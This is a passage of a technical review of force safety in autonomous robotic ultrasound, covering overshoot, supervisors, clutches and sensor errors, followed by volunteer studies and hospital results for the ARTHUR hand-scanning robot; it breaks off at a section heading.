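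A designer can compensate for a limited amount of overshoot by starting the retreat earlier. To stay below 10 N on the agar, however, the robot would have to start retreating 20 N earlier, before it touched the surface. The alternative is to shorten the delay, which would have to be under 0.04 seconds with a trigger at 6 N.

### A supervisor that retreats at 5 N

Jeong and colleagues tested a limit of this kind in September 2026. Their robot is meant to keep an organ such as the bladder in view while a clinician performs a procedure. A force loop moves the probe in or out to hold the contact force at a set point. A separate supervisor blocks any command to press harder once the force is above 4.5 N, and makes the arm retreat at 5 N. The arm also retreats if commands stop arriving.

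The test bench was a torso mannequin with an inflatable tube under its abdominal pad. Filling the tube from a 500 mL syringe lifted the pad against a printed copy of the probe. The copy produces no image, so this bench tested only force control.

With the pad still, the robot held eight set points between 0.5 and 4.0 N, each with a mean error within 0.05 N. At the 4.0 N set point, four of five syringe injections pushed the force past 5 N. The supervisor triggered a retreat each time. The force stayed above 5 N for 0.12 to 1.19 seconds and fell below the 4.5 N warning line within 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. Blocking commands at 4.5 N could not prevent these overshoots because the syringe was raising the force.

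If the simple model holds and the delay was the same each time, these durations roughly indicate how close the retreat came to failing. The force stays above the limit for at least as long as the delay, so the delay was at most 0.12 seconds. For the force to stay high for 1.19 seconds, the pad must have been rising at no less than 90% of the retreat's speed. A slightly faster injection would have kept the force above 5 N until the syringe was empty.

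At set points of 3.5 N and below, the force never reached the warning line, so the choice of set point provided much of the protection. At 4.0 N, the force crossed the line in four of five injections. That is too few injections to estimate how often a crossing would occur, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

Jeong and colleagues also report 70 events per condition, but these come from a separate comparison of the force loop on and off, not from tests of the supervisor. The loop did not lower the peak force during an injection, which was 0.83 N with the loop on and 0.74 N with it off (presumably measured as a rise above the starting force). It did bring the force back down faster, at 0.23 N per second instead of 0.13. The loop needs 12 seconds (its time constant) to correct about 63% of an error, but the syringe delivers its 500 mL in a few seconds,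 so only the supervisor protects against a quick movement.

The robot also used a real probe to scan a second phantom, a block of agar and gelatin with a balloon of water inside. Filling the balloon pushed the force to 5.07 N and triggered a retreat. The target stayed in view, so a brief retreat does not have to end the scan.

### What a phantom cannot show

Phantom tests can measure two quantities in the overshoot formula, the robot's delay and its retreat speed, and these should be much the same in a clinic. The stiffness and speed of the surface will vary by patient and body part. The syringe was deliberately faster than irrigation, which changes an organ's volume over tens of seconds or minutes, but it was probably slower than a flinch. A mannequin also doesn't feel pain, tense its muscles under the probe or grab the robot arm. Jeong and colleagues don't claim clinical validation.

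Many phantoms do not move, so tests on them miss most of the difficulty of controlling force. In *Design and Evaluation of a Compliant Quasi-Direct Drive End-Effector*, Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2024) tested a spring-like probe holder on supermarket pork. With the pork still and a target of 5 N, the root-mean-square (RMS) error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.04 N. When a motor moved the pork up and down to imitate breathing, the error rose to 0.77 N. Replacing the pork with a moving gel phantom lowered the error to 0.46 N, a much smaller change than the one caused by adding movement.

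Averages can also hide the problem. Under the same breathing motion, an ordinary robot arm with a rigid holder pressed with a mean force of 4.94 N, almost exactly the target, but it spent 21% of the time above 7.5 N.

Chen and colleagues also imitated a sudden movement by pushing the pork 20 mm towards the probe in a quarter of a second. The target force was 5 N, but the force peaked at 28.57 N with the rigid holder and at 13.94 N, still nearly three times the target, with the compliant one. The compliant holder has a motor with a low gear ratio, so the patient can push the probe back without waiting for the software. It also had its own controller, which ran at 143 cycles per second against 100 for the arm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mechanics.

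### When the force reading is wrong

A supervisor acts on the sensor reading, which may differ from the force on the patient. If the reading is too low by an amount b, the retreat starts late and the peak becomes:

F_peak = F_L + b + k v τ

Foster and colleagues show how large b can be on an arm with no force sensor. Their robot estimates contact force from its joint torques. They compared the estimate with a scale at five force levels in each of eight arm poses. The controller held its own estimate within 0.02 N of the set point every time, yet the estimate differed from the scale by 0.41 N RMS and by up to 1.11 N. After the arm pulled away from the surface, the reading in free air was wrong by 1.19 N RMS. These errors matter little for their safety stop at 30 N, but a robot that warns at 4.5 N and retreats at 5 N could easily exceed both limits without responding.

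The usual remedy is to zero the reading just before contact. The robot must then detect contact without relying on the uncorrected reading. The controller that Arefin and Tiryaki released in September 2026 uses the ultrasound image, which is dark while the probe is in the air and brightens when sound enters the tissue. The software sums the brightness of each column of the image and registers contact when the brightest column passes a threshold.

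The robot keeps the last 1,000 force readings, taken over one second. When it detects contact in the ultrasound image, it averages the oldest 600 readings and uses the result as zero. It discards the latest 400 because images arrive only about nine times a second, so the probe may already have been touching when those readings were taken. But if too little gel kept the image dark for several seconds, the probe could already be pressing with 3 N during all 600 readings. The robot would then subtract 3 N from every later reading and press too hard. A designer could guard against this by rejecting any zero that differs greatly from the previous one.

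The image also shows where a curved probe is touching. Arefin and Tiryaki use an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected the probe to a target position. A conventional version keeps the tip of the probe at the target while the probe rolls from side to side. Their probe has a face with a radius of 50 mm, so rolling it by 15 degrees about a fixed tip pushes the lowest part of the face deeper by:

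50 × (1 − cos 15°) = 1.7 mm

At a stiffness of 5 N/mm, this adds 8.5 N without any command to move down. The proposed controller avoids most of the extra force by moving its control point along the curved face as the contact moves.

In a rolling test on agar, the peak force fell from 31.56 N with the conventional controller to 20.09 N with the new one. A separate sensor under the agar measured both peaks, independently of the robot's own readings. The conventional controller did not update the contact point or zero its readings as the new one did, so the test cannot show how much each change contributed to the drop. Starting from the nominal 15 N, the spring model predicts a peak of only 23.5 N for the conventional controller. The remaining force of about 8 N may come from agar that stiffens as the probe goes deeper, or from errors in the readings.

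The agar was flat and uniform, and the position of its surface was known. Tissue contrast can vary, and structures such as ribs cast shadows in the image. Arefin and Tiryaki note that these effects could disrupt both contact detection and the estimate of the contact's position.

Rotation causes trouble on a flat probe too, because the force changes before the next image arrives. Foster and colleagues derive a limit on the speed of rotation from this formula:

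ΔF = (g ω / a) × (1 − e^(−aT))

Here ΔF is the change in force, ω is the rotation speed, g is the change in force per radian, a is the rate at which the force loop corrects errors, and T is the look-ahead time. With their values (g = 37 N per radian, a = 6.6 per second and T = 0.1 seconds), rotating at 0.2 radians per second (about 11 degrees per second) changes the force by up to 0.55 N.

On a curved gelatin phantom, a controller that calculated this limit while running had an RMS force error 0.40 N lower in the first second than a controller without the limit, but took 0.94 seconds longer to align the probe. A fixed cap of 0.2 radians per second, which a person had chosen using the model, did equally well on force and was 0.32 seconds faster than the calculated limit.

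### Scanning, recovery and a doctor's hand

An ultrasound robot should press steadily while it scans, approach the skin gently after losing contact, and stop resisting when a doctor takes hold of the probe. Switching between separate controllers for these situations can be dangerous. Suppose the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1.5 N/mm, the value that Arefin and Tiryaki use, and a doctor moves the probe 50 mm aside to add gel. If the robot switches back to its old target when the doctor lets go, the spring pulls the probe towards that target with a force of 75 N.

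Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Interaction Control of Ultrasound Scanning Robots with Safe Human Guidance*, prevent this by resetting the target to the probe's current position for as long as the doctor is guiding it, so no pull builds up. They also change the stiffness gradually:

K = (1 − a_h)(1 − a_f) K_max

The weight a_h rises from 0 to 1 as a hand approaches the probe, and a_f rises from 0 to 1 as the contact force increases. With the settings used, the arm has 79% of its maximum stiffness at a contact force of 10 N, 50% at 12.5 N, 25% at 15 N and 6% at 20 N. The arm therefore becomes less stiff as a patient leans into the probe. If the force still exceeds a preset limit, the robot makes an emergency stop.

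A camera measures the distance to the doctor's hand, and hand guidance starts when a_h reaches 0.8, at about 16 cm. The arm therefore goes slack before the doctor touches it, but a hand that only passes near the probe could also trigger hand guidance.

After losing contact, the robot follows a smooth eight-second path that starts and ends at zero speed. However, the path ends on the scanning trajectory, which lies 3 cm under the skin so that the arm keeps pressing. If the probe starts 10 cm from that target, its planned speed at the skin is about 21 mm per second, close to the path's maximum of 23. A path that slowed down at the skin would bring the probe into contact more gently.

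The published control loop also sets no limit on recoveries. Yan and colleagues had a volunteer turn away from the probe and counted it as a success when the robot followed. A patient who keeps turning away may want the scan to stop, so repeated loss of contact would be a sensible trigger for human confirmation.

Gradual changes in stiffness still carry some risk, because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. At 20 mm from the target, an increase from 0.5 to 1.5 N/mm raises the stored energy from 0.1 to 0.3 joules, and the motors supply the difference. A controller is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has taken in, and engineers use this property to prove that contact with a person stays stable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their variable stiffness violates passivity.

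In *A Unified Interaction Control Framework for Safe Robotic Ultrasound Scanning*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe their later design, which has six modes and also handles accidental contact. If a doctor bumps the arm, the elbow can give way while the probe stays on its path, because the arm has one more joint than it needs to position the probe. The paper argues that this controller is passive, but it relies on an earlier proof for a similar controller instead of giving its own. The stiffness formula is also doubtful as printed, because it includes a factor that falls almost to zero when the probe is near the neck, which would leave the arm nearly limp during a normal scan.

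### Clutches that need no software

A mechanical clutch can limit force without a sensor, a controller or a planner. *Analysis of a Customized Clutch Joint Designed for the Safety Management* (Wang, Housden and colleagues, 2019) describes one built into the joint that tilts an ultrasound probe down onto the abdomen. Springs press steel balls into holes in the joint's gears. In normal use the balls lock the joint to its motor. When the patient pushes back hard enough, the balls pop out and the motor no longer drives the probe.

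In 30 tests with the arm in its neutral posture, the clutch tripped at 21.98 N on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96 N. An engineer can adjust the tripping force between 17 and 24 N by turning a bolt. The clutch responds to torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the joint, so the tripping force changes with the arm's posture. Wang and colleagues calculated a range of 19.9 to 25.7 N over 30 realistic positions on the abdomen, and up to 32.1 N at the most extreme joint angles. The robot drove the probe steadily down onto a force sensor in the tests, so they do not show how high the force would go if a patient jerked upwards, when the mass of the arm would also resist the movement.

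After the clutch trips, the part of the arm beyond it still rests on the patient with a force of up to 15 N, and someone has to reset the clutch by hand. If the motor keeps running, the balls drop into the next holes and the clutch trips again. The belt in Chen and colleagues' probe holder gives similar protection by slipping above 15 N. They had wanted it to slip closer to 20 N, but the plastic frame bent too easily.

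Wang and colleagues recommend using the clutch in addition to force control, and treat a clutch trip as a sign that the force control has failed. Jiang and colleagues describe another spring mechanism, with a maximum force of 10 N, and point out that such devices cannot adjust the force precisely during a scan. The team behind the clutch later added a force sensor to make precise adjustment possible.

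The main advantage of a clutch is that it still works when the software is wrong. If a planning error allowed 30 N on the neck, the clutch would still trip at about 22 N. However, that is well above the force a carotid scan needs, and a lower setting would interrupt some abdominal scans, in which sonographers have pressed with as much as 36.5 N. Nobody can turn the bolt to adjust the clutch as the probe moves from one part of the body to another, so the software must still protect the neck from a force of 15 N.

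## Autonomous scans of volunteers

A person being scanned has bone and muscle under the skin, makes small movements, and can object. Three studies have tested autonomous scanning on people, with different amounts of human preparation. *A fully autonomous robotic ultrasound system for thyroid scanning* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FARUS, which examines the thyroid gland in the neck. *Trust, Safety and Efficacy of Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Vascular Imaging Collection* (Oca, Lasso Velasco and colleagues) describes scans of blood vessels in the forearm at Duke University. *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* (Zheng, Geale and colleagues, 2026) describes scans at King's College London of the body's main artery where it runs through the belly.

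| | Thyroid (FARUS) | Forearm vessels | Abdominal aorta |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 student volunteers and 19 patients, sitting | 31 volunteers, one arm strapped down | Ten healthy volunteers |
| What the robot chose | Where to search, probe angle, path, which lumps to rescan | Small changes in height along a fixed line | Path within a region, height and angle of the probe |
| What a person set or confirmed | Nothing for the individual scan | A researcher chose the line and the participant approved a similar one | The operator drew the region and confirmed the force band |
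| Force | 2–4 N, stop above 4.5 N | 3 N scan and 10 N press, stop above 13 N | Usually 8–12 N, capped below 15 N |
| Other ways to stop | Collision, leaving the work area, large movement, wheeled chair | None described | Button held by the volunteer, operator takeover |
| Result | All 89 scans reported as successful | 31 presses and 25 scans completed | Usable images from all ten |

### FARUS starts without an approved plan

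Two years before the aorta study, a separate team, Su and colleagues, published FARUS, a robot that scans the thyroid. It leaves fewer choices to a person than the aorta robot does, and nobody approves a path or a force for the individual participant. The participant sits with gel on the neck and turns their head. The robot uses a depth camera to locate the joints of the head and neck, and estimates the thyroid's position from them. The probe moves in at 10 mm per second, slows to 5 mm per second near the skin, and searches until enough of the gland shows in the image. It then sweeps along the gland and scans any suspected nodule (a lump in the gland) again from another angle.

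Su and colleagues list five safety measures. Participants take an allergy test for the gel. The arm stops automatically if it hits something, and a member of staff watches it. The arm also stops if it reaches out more than 45 cm or if the contact force exceeds 4.5 N. The chair has wheels, so a participant who feels uncomfortable can roll away even if every sensor has failed. The scan also ends if the participant moves more than 2 cm sideways within a second, or 5 cm forwards or backwards.

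A small movement of the neck can push the force to its limit. The controller assumes that tissue has a stiffness of 0.125 to 0.5 N/mm. If the probe is already pressing with 4 N, a neck movement of 1 to 4 mm towards it adds the 0.5 N needed to reach the limit, unless the robot retreats in time. Su and colleagues also saw the force fluctuate near the cartilage at the top of the gland. Some automatic stops therefore seem likely, but Su and colleagues don't report how many occurred, so a "successful" scan might have run without a break or needed several restarts.

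The participant numbers don't add up either. Su and colleagues describe the 70 volunteers as 19 women and 41 men, which makes 60. The mistake is probably in the split between women and men, because 70 people answered the questionnaire and the total of 89 participants consists of 70 volunteers and 19 patients. The text also says FARUS found nodules in 13 patients, but the tables list findings in 14.

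FARUS missed eight nodules that a doctor had found, including a 23 mm nodule that was larger than any it detected. None of the safety measures could have caught this, because the robot was moving normally and pressing gently.

### A forearm strapped in place

The Duke robot plans its path from a single depth image of the forearm. The camera is mounted on the robot and needs to be at least 20 cm from the skin, so it can't check the forearm's position once the probe is in contact. The path stays correct only if the forearm doesn't move.

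Participants followed on-screen videos to strap themselves into a restraint that held the hand and upper arm and kept the elbow straight. Oca and colleagues also fitted distance sensors to detect movement, but the readings varied by more than 1 cm even when the participant was still, so in practice only the straps guarded against movement.

A researcher chose a straight line about 6 cm long, and the participant approved a similar line on the screen. The robot touched the skin with a force of 3 N, increased it to 10 N, returned to 3 N and slid along the line. Pressing harder helps distinguish veins, which collapse, from arteries, which stay open. Of the 66 vessels in the images, 21 collapsed.

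The robot completed all 31 presses and 25 of the 31 scans. In the completed scans, its force averaged 3.09 N and ranged from 0.84 to 7.00 N. The other six scans ended early, apparently when a corner of the probe ran onto firm muscle or bone. The controller could adjust the probe only relative to its centre, and it used data smoothed over the last 50 readings, or half a second. In all six cases the probe was already rising, but too slowly. The automatic stop used raw readings, so smoothing didn't delay it.

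Oca and colleagues report that every press and scan stayed under the 13 N threshold. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the stop, which triggers only above 13 N. If the stop worked as described, the force exceeded 13 N at least briefly in each of the six scans it ended, and could have risen further while the arm reversed. Elsewhere they write that these scans ended when the force approached the threshold. They give the range of forces only for the completed scans, but a hospital would want to know the peak force in the other six.

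Participants rated the system on a five-point scale before and after the procedure:

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is capable of collecting vein images | 3.8 | 5 |
| Robot is reliable at collecting vein images | 3.8 | 5 |
| Safety of the robot procedure | lower | 4.8 |
| Comfort of the robot procedure | no significant difference | 4.3 |
| Comfort of the restraint | higher | 3.4 |

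Volunteers rated the restraint less comfortable than the robot. Men gave the restraint an average of 2.8 and women 4.1, and some of the men had arms that were close to the limit of the sizes it was designed to fit.

A reliability score of 5 means "all of the time", yet the robot failed to finish about one scan in five. The researchers didn't tell the six participants that their scans had stopped early, and the arm rose just as it does after a normal scan. Those six showed no noticeable difference in trust, comfort or perceived safety. A smooth withdrawal apparently doesn't alarm people, which is useful when choosing a safe state. But the score is weak evidence of how far people would trust a robot they knew had stopped.

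### A force band for each volunteer

The King's College London robot screens for aneurysms, bulges in the aorta that can burst. A clinician first scans the volunteer by hand. The robot then holds the probe over the aorta at several forces, and the team picks a force range that gives a usable image and feels comfortable. The operator drags a rectangle over a 3D model of the abdomen and confirms the force range, and the robot plans and carries out the automatic sweep.

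This confirmation is better informed than the one at Duke, because the operator approves a force that the team has just tried on the same person. But it takes time, and the whole robotic session lasts 15 to 30 minutes for a sweep of 30 seconds to a minute.

On average, 71.6% of force readings were inside the confirmed band, ranging from 59.3% to 96.0% across volunteers. Another 19.4% were within 1 N of the band, 6.3% were 1 to 2 N outside it, and 2.7% were more than 2 N outside. In a 30-second sweep, 2.7% is about 0.8 seconds. Zheng and colleagues don't report the highest force or how many of these readings were too high. With a band of 8 to 12 N, a reading more than 2 N outside could be 5 N, barely enough to see the aorta, or 14.5 N, close to the cap.

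The force was steadier on heavier volunteers. This fits the spring model, since the force changes less per millimetre on soft tissue. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat the correlation as exploratory because they tested only ten people. *Design of a Cost-Effective Ultrasound Force Sensor and Force Control System* reports an earlier test in which the force controller kept 65% of the readings within the range for good images during a one-minute scan.

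The 15 N cap, with a mechanical clutch as backup, kept the robot's force well below what clinicians sometimes use. Peak forces in the ten manual scans ranged from 5 to 55 N with a median of 15 N, so about half exceeded the cap. Two clinicians still judged that the robot had produced usable images of every volunteer, including the heaviest.

The software's diameter measurements differed from the clinician's by 1.45 mm on average, and nine of the ten were within 3 mm. In the worst case, it measured a 16.2 mm aorta as 11.6 mm. The ten images appear to come from the clinician's manual scans, with one selected frame per volunteer, so the result is evidence about the measuring software and doesn't show that the robot can find the aorta, choose a frame and measure it as accurately.

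Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of interruption over about eight hours of operation with volunteers and more than 20 hours with phantoms. The robot sometimes paused because the chosen region extended beyond its reach, and the team then returned it to its starting position and moved the volunteer slightly. The force signal also rarely cut out after more than an hour of continuous use. When it did, the system reconnected the sensor within a second and waited for it to restart before continuing.

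No volunteer pressed the emergency stop, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the robot caused no discomfort. The questionnaires, in which all ten volunteers reported no pain or discomfort, are better evidence, because someone might put up with discomfort rather than cut the power to an expensive machine in front of the people who built it.

### Approval before a scan and help during it

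People who confirm a scan before it starts can only use what they know at that point. The Duke participants could not have known that the corner of the probe would catch on a muscle. The line they approved was also only similar to their own path, so a mistake specific to their path might not have appeared on the screen. Even if shown the exact path, most people without medical training couldn't judge whether it was good.

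Escalation deals with problems that appear during a scan, such as a need for more gel. According to Qin and colleagues, a person still has to apply gel at the start, even for autonomous systems. In one carotid scan by Yan and colleagues, a doctor took over the probe for 16 seconds partway through to add gel. Supervision worked well here because the doctor noticed the problem and stepped in, but an escalation policy would require the robot to detect the problem and request help.

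In all three volunteer studies, the robot makes small corrections and stops when it reaches certain limits, but no study describes the robot proposing a new plan and asking a person to approve it. At Duke, a high force reading ended the procedure. A robot with an escalation policy might have lifted off, shown the researcher where the force rose, and asked whether to try a line further from the muscle.

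The aorta robot depends on its operator to replan. It analyses the images only after the sweep, so it can't detect during the sweep whether the aorta is in view. If the aorta doesn't show clearly, the team repeats the sweep with different settings.

To fix this, the robot would need a separate check that the aorta is present, as well as feedback from the existing image-quality score. Zheng and colleagues used a score of about 5 out of 100 as a guide when choosing the force. In the sweep of the heaviest volunteer, frames that the clinician graded "good" or "acceptable" scored only about 1 to 4, while several high-scoring frames didn't show the aorta. A robot that asked for help whenever the score fell below 5 would have interrupted the scan over usable images and continued through some that didn't show the aorta.

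Human preparation can also protect volunteers in ways that go unnoticed until the robot takes over that step. In *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* (2026), the peak force in kidney scans averaged 4.3 N when a person placed the probe. When the robot placed it, the average rose to 10.2 N, with a standard deviation of 6.2 N, because the probe first touched the skin over a bony part of the spine. This increase in force could not be detected from the success rate alone, which was 96% with manual placement and 100% with automatic placement.

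### How often the robots needed help

None of the three studies reports an escalation rate. Zheng and colleagues planned to record operator interventions and the time needed to find the aorta again, but they report neither, nor do they say how many sweeps they repeated. Usable images from all ten volunteers would be a stronger result if the first sweep had been enough each time.

The six early stops at Duke are the closest substitute, since the robot could not finish alone in those cases. Six in 31 is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 37%. This is a rate of stopping, and a robot with better local recovery might need a person less often.

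A smaller thyroid study does report how often a person was needed. In *Feasibility and preliminary validation of an autonomous robotic ultrasound system*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on 21 consecutive participants, and it completed 20 of the scans without human intervention. One intervention in 21 scans is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 24%. The intervention rate may also differ from the escalation rate, because a person can step in without a request from the robot.

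That robot fully covered the isthmus, the strip joining the two halves of the thyroid, in only 80% of participants, so at least three of the scans that ran without intervention must have missed part of it. A low intervention rate is reassuring only if the robot, or someone watching it, can recognise an incomplete scan.

### People who were not scanned

The rule of three puts a limit on what the clean results can support. The table treats each participant as one independent trial.

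| Clean result | People | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excessive discomfort, forearm study | 31 | 10% | 9% |
| No pain or discomfort, aorta study | 10 | 30% | 26% |
| No unsuccessful scan, all FARUS participants | 89 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| No unsuccessful scan, FARUS patients only | 19 | 16% | 15% |

The calculation for FARUS covers completed scans but not discomfort. Su and colleagues write that most participants felt safe and had no adverse reactions, so a few may have had them. Some participants also reported anxiety.

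These bounds apply to people like those in each study, and the studies excluded some of the people most likely to have trouble. The FARUS study excluded anyone who couldn't hold their head steady, although the system's movement limit matters most for them. Zheng and colleagues excluded people who couldn't tolerate pressure from the probe, so it is less surprising that nobody reported discomfort. They also excluded people who were pregnant, had an implanted abdominal device or had recently had abdominal surgery.

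Nine of the ten volunteers were aged 20 to 30, while aneurysm screening is for older people. The tenth, aged 50 to 60 with a body mass index of 33, came close to the people the robot is meant for. None of the ten had a known aneurysm, and the widest aorta measured 17.9 mm. The software also assumes a roughly circular or elliptical vessel, which an aneurysm may not be.

The Duke study has a similar gap. Oca and colleagues want ultrasound to find deeper veins in people who are frail, obese or having cancer treatment, because the usual infrared method often fails for them. Their volunteers were aged 20 to 60, two-thirds were 33 or younger, and they were screened for injuries. Softer parts of the body may also need a different controller. In her dissertation, *Development, Safety, and Patient Trust of Autonomous Robotic Medical Ultrasound Diagnostics* (2022), Oca found that the system worked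 better on a stiff commercial breast phantom than on a softer, more realistic one.

The Duke results can't show what would happen if a participant coughed and pulled an unstrapped arm upwards, because the straps remove the movement that a force controller would otherwise have to handle. With the hand and upper arm strapped, a participant also can't pull away and depends on the robot to let go, whereas a FARUS participant can roll the chair back.

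Strapping the robot to the patient is another way to deal with movement. In *Beyond hospital reach* (2025), a lightweight liver-scanning robot sat on the abdomen and moved with it. Contact forces stayed stable while people breathed freely (11 per view), a condition the forearm study could not test. But a patient can't roll away from a strapped-on robot, so it would need a quick release that the patient can reach.

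## ARTHUR, an ultrasound robot in hospital use

ARTHUR (Arthritis Ultrasound Robot) scans the hands of people with known or suspected arthritis. It is a commercial product that hospitals use on patients, unlike the robots in the three volunteer studies. The Danish company ROPCA makes both ARTHUR and DIANA, the software that scores the images. In September 2022, ARTHUR received the CE mark it needed for sale in Europe, according to the University of Southern Denmark (2022), where the project began. ROPCA counted more than 5,400 scans in six European countries by August 2026, as reported in Imaging Technology News' *Danish Firm Receives FDA Clearance for Ultrasound Robot, AI Software* (2026).

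Rheumatoid arthritis inflames the lining of the joints, which is called synovitis, and can destroy the joints if untreated. A greyscale ultrasound image shows the thickened lining, and a Doppler image shows the extra blood flow. Doctors grade the thickening and the blood flow each from 0 to 3 and usually count a grade of 2 or 3 as disease.

### A hand scan from start to finish

The patient does much of the preparation. *Ultrasound joint examination by an automated system versus by a rheumatologist* describes a set-up in which the patient scans an ID card, follows spoken and on-screen instructions, spreads gel on one hand and lays it on a table with a touchscreen. A camera finds the joints, and a robotic arm places an ordinary ultrasound probe on each joint in turn, recording a greyscale and a Doppler image. Halfway through, the robot tells the patient to wipe off the gel and prepare the other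 hand.

A full scan covers 11 joints in each hand: the wrist, the five knuckles, and the next joint along the thumb and each finger. The probe therefore has to touch the patient at least 22 times. The University of Southern Denmark gave the robot's capacity as four patients an hour. But Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust's *ARTHUR ultrasound scan* (2026), a leaflet for patients at an English hospital, allows 20 to 25 minutes for each scan, so a clinic could expect at most three an hour.

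*Performance of an artificial intelligence model compared with multiple human experts* (Weber, Terslev and colleagues, 2026) describes how DIANA scores the images in two stages. One neural network outlines the bone, the tendons, and a region that contains both the joint lining and the cartilage. A second network, trained on images that experts had scored, grades that region from 0 to 3. DIANA also grades osteophytes, the bony growths typical of osteoarthritis. The doctor receives a report with the scores and can open the image of any joint.

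These accounts don't mention a person confirming the joint positions before the probe comes down, so the patient in effect starts the scan by putting a hand on the table.

### Force limits, stops and retries

ARTHUR's arm is an LBR Med, which ROPCA bought from the German manufacturer KUKA. In KUKA's *Will arthritis robot ARTHUR be a game changer for diagnosis?* (2023), ROPCA's co-founder Thiusius Rajeeth Savarimuthu explains that the arm can make a "soft landing" on the skin using features already in its controller. The arm has sensors in all seven joints. According to Today's Medical Developments' *Rheumatoid arthritis ultrasound robot*, these are redundant torque sensors that detect outside forces so the arm can recognise a collision.

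That explains how the robot can detect contact, but not how much contact it allows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared ARTHUR in June 2026, but the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record lists only administrative details, such as the applicant, dates and decision. KUKA and the patient studies don't give the contact limits either. ROPCA must have chosen them, and they may be in the manual that hospitals receive.

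| Question | What the public accounts give |
|---|---|
| How does the arm sense contact? | Torque sensors in all seven joints |
| How hard does the probe press? | "Steady pressure", with no figure |
| At what force does the arm stop or retreat? | No figure |
| How can a patient end the scan? | By telling staff, who stop it |
| Does the probe hold still or lift off after a stop? | Not described |
| How often does the robot retry a joint? | Not described |
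| When does the robot call for staff? | Not described |

The missing force limit matters because a finger joint has little soft tissue over the bone. If a knuckle were as stiff as the agar phantom (5 N/mm), a probe landing at 10 mm per second would add 5 N if the arm took 0.1 seconds to react. Joint torque sensors can also be inaccurate. Force estimates from Foster and colleagues' arm, which also estimates force from its joints, were off by up to 1.11 N, which would be a large error for a light touch on a sore finger.

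ARTHUR's arm, the KUKA LBR Med, is certified for general medical use, but its certificate can't establish how hard a probe may press on an inflamed knuckle, which depends on what ROPCA programs the arm to do. According to KUKA, ROPCA needed a certified arm, and the LBR Med's existing conformity with medical standards helped ARTHUR reach the market faster. For the early study of 25 patients, the Danish Medicines Agency decided it didn't need to treat ARTHUR as a new medical device, because all the parts were approved and the researchers were using them as approved.

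*Artificial Intelligence in Rheumatology*, a review, reports a study in which ARTHUR had a scanning success rate of 85.5% in 30 patients. No whole number of patients out of 30 gives 85.5%, so the rate is probably per joint. If so, the robot failed on an average of about three of the 22 joints per patient. The review doesn't report whether the robot tried those joints again, skipped them or asked for help.

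ROPCA's own totals also fall short of 22 joints per scan, averaging about 15 (83,500 joints in 5,400 scans). Some scans may have covered only one hand, so the difference is not a failure rate. ROPCA gives no incident count with these totals, so they show how much hospitals have used the robot but not how safely.

### Twenty-five scans with an observer

In the earliest patient study, at Svendborg Hospital in Denmark, a rheumatologist scanned the hands of 25 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and ARTHUR then scanned the same hands. After each scan, the patients rated their pain and discomfort from 0 to 10. The researchers found no significant difference between doctor and robot in pain (p = 0.29) or discomfort (p = 0.20). Someone observed every robotic scan and recorded no safety issues.

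By the rule of three, seeing no problems in 25 patients is compatible with a problem rate of up to about one in eight. The finding of "no difference" from the doctor is also weaker than it sounds, because a modest increase in pain could easily fail to reach significance with so few patients. The comparison used the Stuart–Maxwell test, which compares how often patients chose each score but ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a move from 0 to 1 much like a move from 0 to 9. The robot also always went second, so its pain scores could have been raised by soreness in the hands from the first scan or lowered because patients had got used to the probe.

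All 25 patients in the Svendborg trial were willing to have another scan by ARTHUR, though two didn't find the scan relaxing and three didn't feel confident after it. KUKA describes everyone as feeling "very comfortable", which is more positive than these results. Four patients suggested changes, and three of those comments were mainly about how the robot moved the probe.

Of the 25 patients, 24 wanted the robot to work faster. Landing the probe twice as fast would double the overshoot in force, but moving it faster between joints, while it is in the air, would shorten the scan without increasing the overshoot.

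The researchers excluded patients with severe joint destruction. A camera may have more trouble locating the joints in a badly deformed hand, and a flat probe is more likely to catch on a protruding knuckle, as the corner of the Duke probe did on muscle or bone. These patients also have good reason to want their joints monitored, so a hospital that offers the robot to everyone with arthritis will soon see some of them.

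### Five hundred patients in Düsseldorf

University Hospital Düsseldorf used ARTHUR on a much larger and more varied group. *Automated, Artificial Intelligence-supported Sonographic Examination of the Hands* (Sander, Ormeloh and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 12 weeks, when the robot examined 500 patients. Of these, 200 had rheumatoid arthritis, 100 had psoriatic arthritis (which accompanies the skin disease psoriasis), 50 had osteoarthritis of the hand, and 150 had other conditions.

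| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 479 | 95.8% |
| Transferred but not read | 16 | 3.2% |
| Discontinued, no data transferred | 5 | 1.0% |
| Discontinued for safety reasons | 0 | 0% |

No scan was stopped for safety in 500 patients, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of safety stops, far tighter than the bound from Svendborg. This bound doesn't cover cases where a patient is hurt without anybody deciding to stop the scan. Five patients reported mild pain, although all five would have the scan again. It is unclear whether staff asked every patient about pain or only noted what patients volunteered.

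Sander and colleagues recorded why scans were discontinued, but their abstract doesn't give the reasons for the five that ended early. A scan stopped by a frozen screen and a scan stopped because the robot couldn't reach a finger after six attempts would both count as discontinued for reasons other than safety. Repeated attempts would be useful to know about, because the robot presses on the patient each time.

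In the Düsseldorf study, the robot had difficulty with pronounced deformities and with fingers that would not straighten. The Svendborg study left out patients with these problems, so the Düsseldorf finding is valuable even without figures. Images of 91% of the joints were good or very good. The abstract doesn't break down the other 9%, so a hospital can't tell whether the robot does slightly worse in every hand or fails badly in a few deformed ones. In the second case, staff could identify those patients beforehand and scan them manually.

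The 16 scans that nobody read were a different kind of failure. Those patients went through a 20-minute examination, with a probe pressing on their joints, and got nothing from it. Sander and colleagues don't say whether the software, the images or the doctors were responsible.

### Why doctors still check the scores

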